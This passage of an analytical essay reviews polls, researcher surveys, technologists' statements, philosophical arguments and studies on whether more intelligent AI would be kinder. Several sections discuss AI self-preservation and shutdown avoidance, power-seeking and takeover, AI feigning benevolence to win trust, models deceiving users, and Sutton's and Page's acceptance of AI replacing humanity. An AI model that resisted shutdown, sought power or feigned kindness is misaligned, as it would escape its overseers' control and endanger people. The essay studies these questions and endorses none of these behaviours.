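This person has made the intelligence-morality inference. But a rating of 3 is below the scale's midpoint of 4, so they could reasonably tell YouGov that a superintelligence would treat people poorly.

Myers and Everett's participants gave somewhat similar answers, since in most of the studies their average rating of the more intelligent AI's morality was still below 4. Both they and YouGov's respondents were British adults, so we need not assume that the polls and the experiments reached people with opposite views.

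How an AI treats people also depends on its power, which greater intelligence would increase. As a crude illustration, suppose people estimate the harm an AI will do by multiplying its power by the amount its morality falls short of 7:

- Today's AI, with a power of 1 and a morality of 2, scores 1 × 5 = 5.
- A superintelligence, with a power of 4 and a morality of 3, scores 4 × 4 = 16.

Someone who reasoned this way would expect the superintelligence to be more moral but also to do more than three times as much harm. This reasoning could also explain why fewer YouGov respondents were comfortable with more intelligent AI.

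No one seems to have tested this account directly. YouGov did not ask how a less intelligent AI would treat people, so the 42% who expected poor treatment from a superintelligence cannot be compared with anything. A pollster could ask half of a sample how a superintelligence would treat people and the other half how an AI of ordinary human intelligence would. Separate questions about what each AI would want to do and what it would be able to do would help, because a change in expected power could otherwise hide a change in expected motives.

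### Fiction, wording and distrust of companies

The pessimism in the polls may have other causes. YouGov suggested that decades of Terminator and Matrix films might have influenced its respondents. With no real superintelligence to draw on, many may have thought of one from a film. Myers and Everett's participants, by contrast, mostly had a description of a particular system to think about.

The write-up mentions this only in passing and gives no evidence for it. Answers to another question in the same survey suggest a broader explanation. YouGov asked how people would treat an AI that could think or feel like a human, and 50% said poorly while 15% said well. The respondents were at least as pessimistic about human behaviour as about a superintelligence's. Many of them may expect the powerful to mistreat the weak, whether the powerful are humans or AIs.

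Wording probably affects the answers too, since people may think of an AI's behaviour when they hear "treat us poorly" and its character when they hear "moral". Americans have also answered more favourably when asked whether AI would serve people's interests. In late 2024, according to Rutgers University, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident in AI to act in the public interest. They were presumably thinking of existing systems rather than a superintelligence, but the figures are still a reason not to read too much into any one question.

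The evidence for distrust of AI companies is much better than the evidence for the influence of films. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of these companies. In May, CBS News (2026) found that 78% of Americans thought AI companies and developers were encouraging the use of AI to give themselves more power. In the same poll, 71% thought the companies were trying to make scientific and medical advances, so at least 49% believed both. In Britain, King's College London found that 65% of the public expected AI's economic benefits to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies.

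Someone who expects a superintelligence to serve a company they distrust has reason to fear it, whether or not they think intelligence would make it kinder. Myers and Everett's participants judged a fictional system, so they had less reason to think about real companies. Distrust of companies could explain part of the difference between the polls and the experiments.

However, it explains general attitudes to AI better than it explains the answers about superintelligence, because in those questions YouGov asked how the AI itself would treat people. In September, Quinnipiac University asked Americans whether they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. 52% chose humans, but a large minority (33%) chose the agents.

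### What pollsters seldom ask

Few pollsters ask people why they are or aren't worried about AI. YouGov's poll from the spring of 2026 listed 15 possible harms, such as deepfakes, job losses and more powerful surveillance states. Most were things people might do with AI or side effects of using it, and none involved an AI having bad intentions. The closest was "manipulation of human behavior", which concerned 80% of respondents, but they could have been thinking of advertisers and political campaigns.

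Unless a poll asks people for their reasons, it is impossible to know how many of them inferred that a more intelligent AI would be more moral. The 15% of Britons who expected a superintelligence to treat people well may have thought that intelligence brings kindness, or they may have trusted its developers. Some of the 42% who expected poor treatment may have imagined a hostile machine, and others an indifferent one. Rethink Priorities' survey on extinction risk did collect people's reasons, but it dates from 2023 and did not ask specifically about superintelligence.

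People's answers may also rest on mistaken ideas about what AI can do. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, found that just under half of US adults could accurately assess AI's ability to deceive humans. Someone who thinks AI cannot deceive might take a chatbot's friendly manner as good evidence of its intentions, and might change their mind after learning that it can.

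It is also unclear how firmly people hold these views. Only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll listed AI among their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought it likely to cause human extinction but did not list it. Voters in this second group may think the danger is far off, or that no politician could prevent it. Some may never have considered the question before the poll, and might have answered differently on another day.

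## Surveys, interviews and public statements of technologists

Nobody appears to have asked AI researchers directly whether a more intelligent system would be more benevolent. Surveys usually cover when they expect advanced AI to arrive, how likely they think it is to end in disaster and which arguments about risk they accept. Their answers and interviews give some indirect evidence. A few technologists have said publicly that intelligence brings benevolence, but others who are just as relaxed about AI have different reasons.

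### A tool or an agent

The most relevant survey is *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about 10% replied. The 111 respondents said how far they agreed with nine statements. Some of these mentioned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Six of the statements, slightly reworded, were:

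| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own | 37% |
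| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% |

Field found two clusters of belief and calls them the view of AI as a controllable tool and the view of AI as an uncontrollable agent. People who saw future AIs as tools without goals also tended to think that the risks were overstated and that a misbehaving AI could be turned off. People who expected self-preservation drives to emerge tended to think that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

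The clusters separate respondents only loosely. Since 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought people overstate them, at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

Neither cluster involves the inference that a more intelligent AI would be more moral. A researcher who made this inference would fit neither cluster well. He would expect a very intelligent AI to have goals, unlike the people who see it as a tool, but would agree with them that the risks are overstated. None of the nine statements would have shown that he made the inference.

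The way Field chose the statements is weak evidence that such researchers are uncommon. Field used the language model Claude to extract objections to arguments about AI risk from transcripts of 42 earlier interviews with AI researchers, then turned the nine leading objections into statements. If many of the interviewees had said that a smart enough AI would be good, that objection should have made the list.

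In a written comment, one respondent said that "Intelligence and Autonomy are orthogonal" and that current language models have no intrinsic motivations. The respondent's claim is that a system can be intelligent without having goals at all, which is different from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis despite the similar wording.

### Whether knowing the arguments changes minds

Field also asked how familiar respondents were with ideas from AI safety research, including instrumental convergence. The paper's figures for this idea seem to conflict. According to the abstract, only 21% had heard of it, but according to a table, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves 37% who knew at least a little about it.

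The abstract is wrong. Elsewhere in the paper, 21% is the share who said they knew the idea well or knew a fair amount about it. At least 37% had heard of it, since the other 63% had either never heard of it or had heard the term but knew nothing more. The true figure is probably higher, but Field does not say how many of the 63% had heard the term.

Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think people overstate the risks of AI, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Of those who knew the idea well or fairly well, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research.

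That may be true, but the correlation cannot establish it. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety, and people who think of AI as a tool may see no point in it. Field also recruited most of the safety researchers through an AI safety fellowship, where they would have encountered safety concepts along with other people's concern about AI.

An experiment within the survey gives some reason to doubt Field's explanation. Respondents each read one of four randomly assigned passages, then rated the nine statements again. Three passages warned about advanced technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on the difficulty of giving machines the right goals. The fourth was a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to show that any passage had an effect. The test was weak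 because only 87 people got that far, about 22 per passage, and reading a short extract is a poor substitute for knowing a field.

Comparisons between professions are even weaker evidence. Safety researchers' average agreement that AIs can always be turned off was 1.29 out of 5, compared with 2.93 for academics. But all nine averages for safety researchers are multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from only seven people. The survey also predates the AI systems of 2026, and the share who think AGI is too distant to worry about may well have fallen from the 42% it found.

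The research group AI Impacts has run much larger surveys. In one, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), 68% of 2,778 researchers thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. The researchers were more hopeful than the British public, but there are many possible reasons for their hope. Almost half of the optimists still saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

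The survey also asked the researchers about an argument by Russell that a highly capable machine may pursue goals that do not quite match human values, and will try to keep running and gain resources to achieve them. Just over half called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. This result bears more directly on the inference, because people who thought that intelligence ensures good values would have little reason to consider the problem so important.

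### Interviews from before ChatGPT

Field's transcripts came from Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, who interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. These interviews are now mainly of historical interest. They predate ChatGPT, and according to *Interviews*, the project's summary of its results, 22% of the researchers thought that humanity would never develop AGI. But the interviews lasted up to an hour, so the researchers had time to explain themselves.

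Gates presented two arguments to researchers. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Of the 95 researchers who responded, 55 said at some point that the argument was valid. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut down or limited, and that this is also dangerous. Of the 91 who responded, 55 said at some point that it was valid.

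At some point in the conversation, 58 people also said that the first argument was invalid, so at least 18 must have said both. Gates often argued back, which may have persuaded some people to agree. The coding of the transcripts was also rough. One person who knew what the study was about did most of it, and nobody checked it thoroughly.

Acceptance of the first argument also varied by specialism. More than 80% of the 17 people working on safety and related topics such as privacy and fairness accepted it, compared with less than half of those in computer vision and language processing. People who thought that AGI would never arrive were less likely to accept the argument, though whether AGI will arrive has no bearing on what such a system would do. They may have found it hard to take seriously an argument about something they thought impossible.

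The researchers who rejected the arguments mostly relied on developers. *Interviews* lists their common objections to the first argument:

- Developers will solve the problem in the normal course of their work.
- They will test systems before releasing them.
- They will not give an AI an objective that causes the problem.
- AI does not need to match human intentions perfectly.
- Humans have conflicting values and intentions too.

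None of these objections is that a sufficiently intelligent system would understand human values and therefore share them. That objection is also absent from the longer account Gates (2022) gave in a Stanford talk covering 86 of the interviews. Some researchers answered the second argument by saying that people could physically stop an AI, or could avoid telling it that it can be shut down. Both are ways of controlling an AI, and they would be unnecessary if it were sure to be good.

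Two of the objections could rest on an unstated assumption that smarter AI is kinder. One is that the problem will solve itself as AI advances. Most people who said this presumably expected engineers to get better at their jobs, but some may have expected a smarter AI to work out what people want and do it. The analysts warned that the answers they put in this category were very mixed, and Gates was unsure what people meant by the objection.

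The other argument is that humans have conflicting values too. On this view, an AI is roughly one more person with whom others will sometimes disagree, which assumes that it would be about as decent as a human. Gates replied that humans resemble one another in biology and culture, that most of them have little power, and that a very advanced AI could differ from them in both respects.

Somebody may still have inferred outright that smarter AI would be kinder, since a list of common objections leaves out rare ones. Even a researcher who accepted the first argument could have made this inference. They could agree that a very intelligent system would depart from its designers' intentions, but believe that it would do so because it knew better. However, that researcher should then have objected to the claim that such a departure is dangerous.

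In *Interview with cvgig* (2022), an anonymous computational neuroscientist who took the dangers of AI seriously completely agreed with the first argument, because neither a company nor a whole society could ever settle clearly on what an AI should aim for. The researcher thought that to give people what they want, the system would have to be something like a person or else have complete control of people. Better optimisation would not help, in the researcher's view, because the difficulty lay in stating the objective.

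In *Interview with David Duvenaud* (Gates, 2022), the machine learning researcher compared humanity's position to that of other primates, whose relatives produced a species slightly smarter than they were and "very slightly unaligned" with them. Monkeys now have no say in whether people build them a nice zoo or find another use for their jungle. In this comparison, greater intelligence brings power over others without much concern for them.

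### Technologists who expect intelligence to bring benevolence

Public statements show that some technologists have deliberately inferred that smarter AI would be kinder, and have defended that inference. They can't show how common the belief is among technologists, because the people who make such statements are usually prominent, unusually interested in the subject, or both.

Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best-known example because he later became one of the most prominent people to warn that superintelligence would kill everyone. As a teenager, he wrote in *Staring into the Singularity* (1996) that humanity's only responsibility was to produce something smarter than itself, and that any problems beyond that were not for humans to solve. In *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008), he explained that he had believed any superintelligence would automatically do what was right, and would understand what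 was right better than people could.

The young Yudkowsky reasoned that moral questions have true answers, that a superintelligence would find them, and that finding them would be enough to make it act on them. The orthogonality thesis denies the last step, from moral competence to moral motivation.

He changed his mind gradually. Around 2000 he began working on how to give an AI good goals, at first as a precaution in case he was wrong about morality. He later concluded that a superintelligence would have no reason to care about right and wrong unless its designers had made it care.

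In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was then working on AI safety at OpenAI, argues that intelligence and good goals tend to go together unless something separates them. His main reason is that education seems to have improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them. He accepts that a superintelligence could have an absurd or terrible goal, whereas the young Yudkowsky thought intelligence guaranteed good goals. The AI commentator Alan D. Thompson, who used to advise the families of gifted children, also expects greater intelligence to bring greater goodness.

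A more recent case is David Dalrymple, known as davidad. He used to direct a programme at ARIA, a British government research agency, that aimed to prove mathematically that AI systems were safe. In *Dialogue*, a written debate from 2026, he describes three stages in his thinking:

- From 1999 to 2012, he believed that an AI superhuman in every cognitive domain would also be superhuman at morality.
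- From 2016 to 2023, he thought that strategic ability and moral ability could come apart. AlphaZero, a program that plays board games at a superhuman level, was strong evidence for this.
- He still thinks that they can come apart. But he now believes that the most efficient way for an AI to become good at strategy is to learn almost all human concepts and make them more coherent, including the concept of good.

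His present view is therefore more about how developers train AI in practice than about intelligence itself. He believes that language models crossed a threshold between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and now grasp what it means to be good instead of merely copying human values. He thinks this makes it much easier to get them to behave well. According to *Alignment with Awakening*, from the interview podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he has lowered his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe to 5%.

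His opponent in the debate replied that neither humans nor language models have discovered any such concept of good. He added that the models regularly lie, and that they contradict themselves depending on how people phrase a question. Davidad agreed that models still often try to deceive their users, and said that they do not yet embody goodness reliably. He compared them to students who understand calculus but make mistakes in an exam.

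Even he does not think every gain in ability would be safe. When asked about giving current AI agents the ability to talk almost anyone into almost anything within five minutes, he said it would be good only if their morality became more robust to match. But when asked whether it would be good for them to be able to improve themselves without supervision, he simply said yes.

He also said that he had regained confidence in his view over the past year by talking to language models about it, and acknowledged that some people would find this suspicious. That suspicion is reasonable, because a model that had only learned to sound good might persuade him just as well. His change of mind is good evidence that an expert can come to hold a version of the inference, but not that the inference is correct.

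### Technologists who expect AI to have no drive to dominate

Many technologists who dismiss the danger of AI takeover make a different argument, that an AI would not want to take over. Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue this in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They say that intelligence does not produce a desire to dominate, any more than horns do. In their view, humans want status and power because these helped their social primate ancestors survive and reproduce. An AI has no such ancestry, so they think it would want to dominate only if someone gave it that desire. LeCun has also argued, on the Lex Fridman podcast, that good AI would keep bad AI in check.

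The psychologist Steven Pinker, who is not a technologist but has influenced this debate, makes a similar argument in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He defines intelligence as the ability to find new ways to reach a goal, and adds that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He thinks people who fear a robot uprising have confused intelligence with the motives that happen to accompany it in humans.

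This is close to Bostrom's starting point. Pinker concludes that a superintelligence need not be hostile, while Bostrom concludes that it need not be friendly. These conclusions are compatible, and both rule out the idea that intelligence by itself makes an AI kind.

They disagree about instrumental convergence. Russell sums up the idea with a robot that fetches coffee: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Gates quoted this line to the audience at Stanford. If the idea is right, AI's lack of a primate past does not offer much protection.

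Replying to Russell in a public Facebook exchange in 2019, LeCun argued that the robot would have no reason to preserve itself once it had delivered the coffee, and that giving a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards would be extremely stupid. By then the disagreement had moved from the effects of intelligence to the competence of the designers. Someone who thought that a smarter machine would be kinder would not need to rely on safeguards.

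LeCun's position resembles Field's controllable tool cluster, so it is probably much more common among AI researchers than the belief that intelligence brings benevolence. The two views are easy to confuse because both LeCun and Aaronson say that people should not be terrified of superintelligence. But evidence that AI systems were seeking power on their own should count more directly against LeCun's view than Aaronson's, and evidence that highly educated people are no kinder than others would matter only to Aaronson's.

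### Technologists who accept that AI might replace humanity

Some technologists are unworried because they would not regard humanity's replacement by AI as a disaster. The most famous statement of this view comes second-hand from the physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), which describes a long argument between the Google co-founder Larry Page and Elon Musk at a party in Napa Valley. According to Tegmark, Page said that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in the evolution of the cosmos, and that the outcome will almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free. When Musk worried that such minds might destroy what humans care about, Page accused him of being "specieist", meaning prejudiced in favour of his own species.

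Musk has told the story many times, including to the broadcaster Tucker Carlson in 2023, and gives it as one of his reasons for helping to found OpenAI. He competes with Google, so he is not a neutral witness. Tegmark's account is more useful because he was there and was friendly with both men, but he too was recalling a conversation at a party. Page does not seem to have published his own version.

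If Tegmark reported him accurately, Page may have made something like the intelligence-morality inference, since it takes a great deal of trust in free digital minds to say that they will almost certainly bring about a good outcome. But Page might consider a universe full of flourishing digital minds good even if those minds had no interest in humans and had pushed them aside. His accusation of speciesism suggests that he was thinking about whose interests should count, and not only about how AI would treat us.

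Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, has defended a similar view under his own name. In *AI Succession*, a talk he gave in 2023, he said that people should prepare for AI to succeed humanity and should not fear it. He set out the argument in four steps in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and there is no agreement on how the world should be run.
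2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, so superintelligence will follow.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession is inevitable, and suggests that people could think of AIs as their offspring and be proud of them. None of the four steps of his argument requires an AI to be kind. The fourth, that intelligent agents accumulate power whatever their goals, resembles the instrumental convergence argument.

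His forecast is also close to Duvenaud's, though the two men feel differently about it. In the interview with Gates, Duvenaud said that whatever takes over in the future would be "having a great time", while people today would struggle to preserve their values. The two men would give similar answers if a survey asked whether AI would replace humanity, and different answers if it asked whether the long-run outcome would be good, but the difference would not come from a disagreement about the motives of intelligent machines.

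### Hinton's proposal to build in care

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, also hopes for a superintelligence that cares about people, but he does not expect intelligence alone to make it caring. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that any smart AI would soon acquire the subgoals of staying alive and gaining more control. He thought trying to keep such a system submissive would fail because it would be much smarter than the people in charge of it.

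He proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts instead. He could think of only one example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, which was a baby and its mother. A mother responds to her baby's crying because evolution has given her a strong motive to. Her much greater intelligence only makes her better at looking after the baby.

Hinton admitted that he did not know how to do this technically. He has also objected to leaving it to the market, since large companies have a duty to maximise profits for their shareholders. He wants people to design these new beings deliberately, and has become somewhat more optimistic that they can. If he believed that smarter AI would be kinder anyway, he would see no need for maternal instincts and would welcome competition between companies to build the smartest system.

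## Arguments and evidence on whether intelligence brings benevolence

Hinton wants to build care into AI because he doubts that intelligence will produce it, and most of the arguments and evidence support his view. Myers and Everett's participants had good reason to expect a smarter AI to be more morally competent, but their expectation that it would also care more is much harder to defend. The main philosophical argument for that expectation depends on three disputed premises. Studies of people and AI models find some links between ability and good conduct, but intelligence causing benevolence is not the only plausible explanation.

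### The argument from moral truth

The young Yudkowsky's reasoning is still the most ambitious case for the intelligence-morality inference, because it would apply to any superintelligence, whoever built it. It has three premises:

1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone wants or believes. Philosophers call this moral realism.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent can find out which moral claims are true.
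3. An agent that knows what is right is motivated to do it. This is moral internalism.

If all three premises hold, a superintelligence should do what is right. If realism is false, there are no moral truths for it to discover. If the second premise is false, moral truths could exist but the AI might be unable to discover them, perhaps because understanding suffering requires the ability to suffer. If internalism is false, the AI could learn that killing is wrong and still kill, much as a person can know the rules of a religion without following them.

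Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and notes that philosophers dispute every part of it. In the survey of philosophers that he cites, by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 56% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 35% towards internalism. Suppose someone gives the first premise a 60% chance, and gives each of the others a 60% chance if the ones before it are true. The chance that all three are true is then:

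0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.22

The argument may also need a stronger form of internalism than many internalists accept. They often say only that a moral judgement brings some motivation, which other desires can outweigh. Someone who thinks it wrong to eat meat may feel uneasy and still order a steak. An AI's moral motivation would protect people only if it outweighed the AI's other goals. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, also rejects the argument, claiming that it rests on a misunderstanding of what internalism implies.

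Even if the argument succeeds, a perfectly moral superintelligence could still treat people very badly, because the true morality might not favour humans. Häggström recalls a passage in which Bostrom imagines that only pleasure matters. A superintelligence that always did right might then turn human brains, along with nearly everything else, into whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggested a compromise that would set aside the Milky Way for people and give up the rest of the accessible universe.

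### Whether an AI would question its own goals

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon put the case for optimism differently in a 2021 article, which Häggström answers in detail. They think the usual argument for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligence could escape human control refers to general intelligence, which covers everything humans can think about, while the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal refers only to skill at achieving goals. Müller and Cannon argue that because humans can think about ethics, a system with superhuman general intelligence should be able to reflect on its goals and see that some of them are terrible.

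Häggström agrees that an AI could reflect on its goals but doubts that it would change them, because it would need a standard for comparing its present goal with an alternative. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips would judge each goal by how many paperclips it leads to, and would nearly always keep the one it has. Dung makes the same point with a footballer who wants his team to win. If he stopped wanting that, he might join the other side, which would be bad for his team. So he has a reason to keep his goal even if he fully understands why someone might prefer another.

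Häggström imagines one exception, in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maker adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and offers to build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The paperclip maker would accept and rewrite its goal, but for the sake of paperclips and not because it had seen that ecosystems matter more.

Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to suppose that a superintelligent Go player could work out that killing everyone would improve its chances of winning, but not that killing everyone is bad. Häggström replies that it could certainly consider the thought that killing everyone is bad. But if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", that thought is false whenever the killing makes no difference to its results, and a very intelligent system should be good at rejecting falsehoods.

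This reply works only if "bad" has no meaning independent of the agent's goals, which moral realists deny. Häggström's defence assumes that an AI can keep a final goal whatever it learns, and he accepts that this assumption is somewhat circular if the three premises about moral truth might be correct. So his disagreement with Müller and Cannon is ultimately about those premises.

Häggström and Dung also reason about an AI with one clear final goal, and real systems may not have one. Aaronson observed in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023) that ChatGPT's goal could be described as being friendly and helpful, predicting the next piece of text, both or neither. An AI with vague or conflicting goals would have less reason to protect them, and moral arguments might change its behaviour, but so might bad arguments. Häggström thinks that people revise their goals partly because they are confused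 about what they want, and that this confusion makes them easy to influence.

### Whether kindness would pay

An AI might behave well without discovering any moral truths. In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) consider three ways greater intelligence might lead to better behaviour. They argue that each is insufficient or unlikely in a highly intelligent AI unless people design for it and conditions are right.

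One reason intelligence might lead to good behaviour is that good behaviour is useful. A shopkeeper who cares only about money may still be honest because cheated customers do not return. A more intelligent shopkeeper would see this more clearly, and an AI that needed people's help would have a similar reason to treat them well. But greater intelligence would also make the AI less dependent on people, so it could eventually weaken this reason, which disappears once the AI can get what it wants without them.

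The second route is a lasting disposition to be benevolent. Others will trust an agent more if they know it will keep its promises even when it would gain by breaking them. An AI might therefore benefit from making itself reliably kind, and the kindness could outlast its need for human help. This would be worthwhile only if people could tell real kindness from an imitation. Otherwise the AI could get the same trust by pretending, and greater intelligence would probably make it better at pretending.

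The third route is that the AI comes to value human welfare for its own sake. This would be the most reassuring, because it would not depend on what people could offer the AI or what they could check. But without the argument from moral truth, it is unclear why intelligence alone would produce this value in an AI that lacked it. Designers might instil it, as Hinton hopes, but then it would come from their work rather than from the AI's intelligence.

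### Education and scientists under Nazism

Aaronson argues from history that education has improved people's goals. He credits it with widening people's empathy and helping to end slavery, and concludes that intelligence and goals must be related in practice.

His main example is the Second World War, which he calls a civilisation-scale test of the orthogonality thesis. He says the academics who supported Hitler were mostly second-rate, while leading figures such as Max Planck and David Hilbert despised Nazi ideology. He names the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan as two of the few exceptions. He also argues that the Allies won partly because their better morals attracted cleverer people.

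Aaronson's example is weaker than it looks. Many of the scientists who left Germany were Jewish or had Jewish relatives, and the Nazis had dismissed them from their posts. They had personal reasons to side with the Allies, and opposing Hitler did not require unusual moral insight. There were also more exceptions than Aaronson suggests. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, both Nobel laureates in physics, were enthusiastic Nazis.

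A more general problem with the argument from education is that nearly all the people whom education may have improved already cared about somebody. A child who steals without realising that it hurts the victim may stop after learning this, because the child never wanted to hurt anyone. The same lesson would not change a thief who doesn't care about the victim. Education could therefore have improved human conduct by helping people act on sympathy they already had, in which case it would not have the same effect on an AI that had none.

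Aaronson could reply that AI systems learn from a huge amount of human writing, so they may not start from nothing. This is a serious point, but it makes good behaviour depend on what an AI learns from as well as how intelligent it is.

### Intelligence and conduct in humans

Statistics on large populations are better evidence than a list of famous physicists. One of the largest studies is *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?* (2012), by Thomas Frisell, Yudi Pawitan and Niklas Långström. They linked the cognitive test scores of about 700,000 Swedish men, recorded at conscription, to court records. Men with higher scores were less likely to have a conviction for violence. The link was about half as strong when the researchers compared full brothers (a regression coefficient of −0.10, against −0.19 among all the men).

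Comparing men who grew up in the same family therefore removed nearly half of the link between test scores and violence. Measurement error accounts for some of that drop, but the rest suggests family background affects both. The remaining link could have causes other than kindness. Intelligent men may find it easier to earn a living legally or to foresee a prison sentence, and some may avoid getting caught.

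Experiments on cooperation come closer to measuring motives. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. Garett Jones (2008) combined results from experiments at many American universities in which students played this game repeatedly. Students cooperated 5% to 8% more often for each additional 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT, an admissions test. The study compared universities, which differ in many ways besides test scores.

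Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos avoided some of these differences by testing participants' intelligence and then having them play within groups of similar ability. The more and less intelligent groups cooperated at similar rates at first, but the more intelligent groups came to cooperate almost all the time, while cooperation declined in the others. This difference disappeared when the researchers made each series of rounds likely to end sooner, which left players less to gain from a good relationship.

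That is what one would expect if intelligence helped people see when cooperation benefits them. This explanation matches the first of Fox and Shulman's routes, and it gives little reason to expect a superintelligence to treat people well if it has nothing to gain from them. All of these studies also cover only the human range of intelligence, and most humans grow up with some concern for others.

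### What is possible and what is likely

None of this refutes the orthogonality thesis, which is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. The thesis is easy to confuse with the much stronger claim that we can learn nothing about an agent's goals from its intelligence. Critics complain that people defend the possibility claim and then write as if they had established the stronger one.

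The name encourages this mistake. Statisticians often call two variables orthogonal when they are uncorrelated. They can also express a correlation as the cosine of an angle, with 90° corresponding to a correlation of 0. Aaronson says he believes at most in a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis". At 80°, for example, the correlation would be about 0.17. Knowing that an AI was highly intelligent would then be slightly reassuring, but many intelligent systems could still have terrible goals.

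If a highly intelligent AI could have harmful goals, a disaster is conceivable. Showing that one is likely requires evidence about how developers build AI and how well their methods work. If intelligence were unrelated to goals, and developers in effect drew an AI's goals at random from all possible ones, a superintelligence would almost certainly want something incompatible with human survival. But developers do not choose goals at random, because they train AI on human writing and want products that help their customers.

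Häggström credits Armstrong with a position between the orthogonality thesis and the argument from moral truth. If an AI's goals can change as it learns, they may eventually settle. Under the orthogonality thesis, they could settle on almost any set of goals, whereas only one set would be possible if the argument from moral truth is right. On Armstrong's middle position, there could be a limited number of possible sets, some of them good for people. Developers would then have to start the AI off close enough to a good one.

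More intelligent AI could also be less benevolent. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will favour selfish AI. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has more options, so it will tend to make more money, and other companies will copy it. If this happened repeatedly, the most successful systems would be very capable and rather ruthless. Regulation and careful design could prevent this, as Hendrycks accepts, but intelligence alone would not.

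### Moral judgements of larger AI models

Researchers can now test whether more capable AI models make better moral judgements, though "better" usually means closer to what people say. The largest such comparison uses the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) gave similar dilemmas to 75 versions of language models, ranging from 0.27 billion to about 1,000 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers).

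The dilemmas varied nine factors, such as the characters' age and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. For each model, Takemoto measured how much each factor changed its choices. He then combined the nine differences between the model and the human average into a single distance, D. Larger models tended to be closer to humans:

D ∝ S^(−0.10)

S is the number of parameters. A model ten times larger has a distance about 21% smaller (10^(−0.10) ≈ 0.79), and halving the distance would require a model about 1,000 times larger. Size accounted for about half of the variation between models. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer to humans, especially the smaller ones.

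*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024), an earlier study of 52 models, also found that larger open models made choices closer to people's. Newer versions of a model were not always closer than older ones. One update to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet brought its choices closer to people's, while an update to the smaller Claude Haiku moved them further away.

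Agreement with the average person is a doubtful measure of morality. In the human data, people were about 30 percentage points more likely to spare someone of high social status than someone of low status, and about 20 points more likely to spare a fit person than an unfit one. A model that valued them all equally would score worse. GPT-4 also lost points for almost always saving the larger group, which people did less consistently. Many people would say the models were right in both cases.

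Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, asked 21 models to rate how wrong the behaviour was in 116 short scenes, and compared their answers with those of a representative sample of Americans. As companies' models became larger and more capable, most of them moved further from the human average. On average, the models were harsher than people about cruelty and unfairness, and more lenient about disloyalty, such as an employee joking with competitors about his company's bad year.

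The two results are compatible. Takemoto used life-and-death dilemmas and an international sample of volunteers, while Kirgis used everyday misconduct and an American sample. The results suggest that the link between a model's capability and its agreement with human moral opinion depends on the topic. Neither study tested whether a model would act on its judgements, so both provide evidence about moral competence but little about moral motivation.

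### A model that acted against its stated judgement

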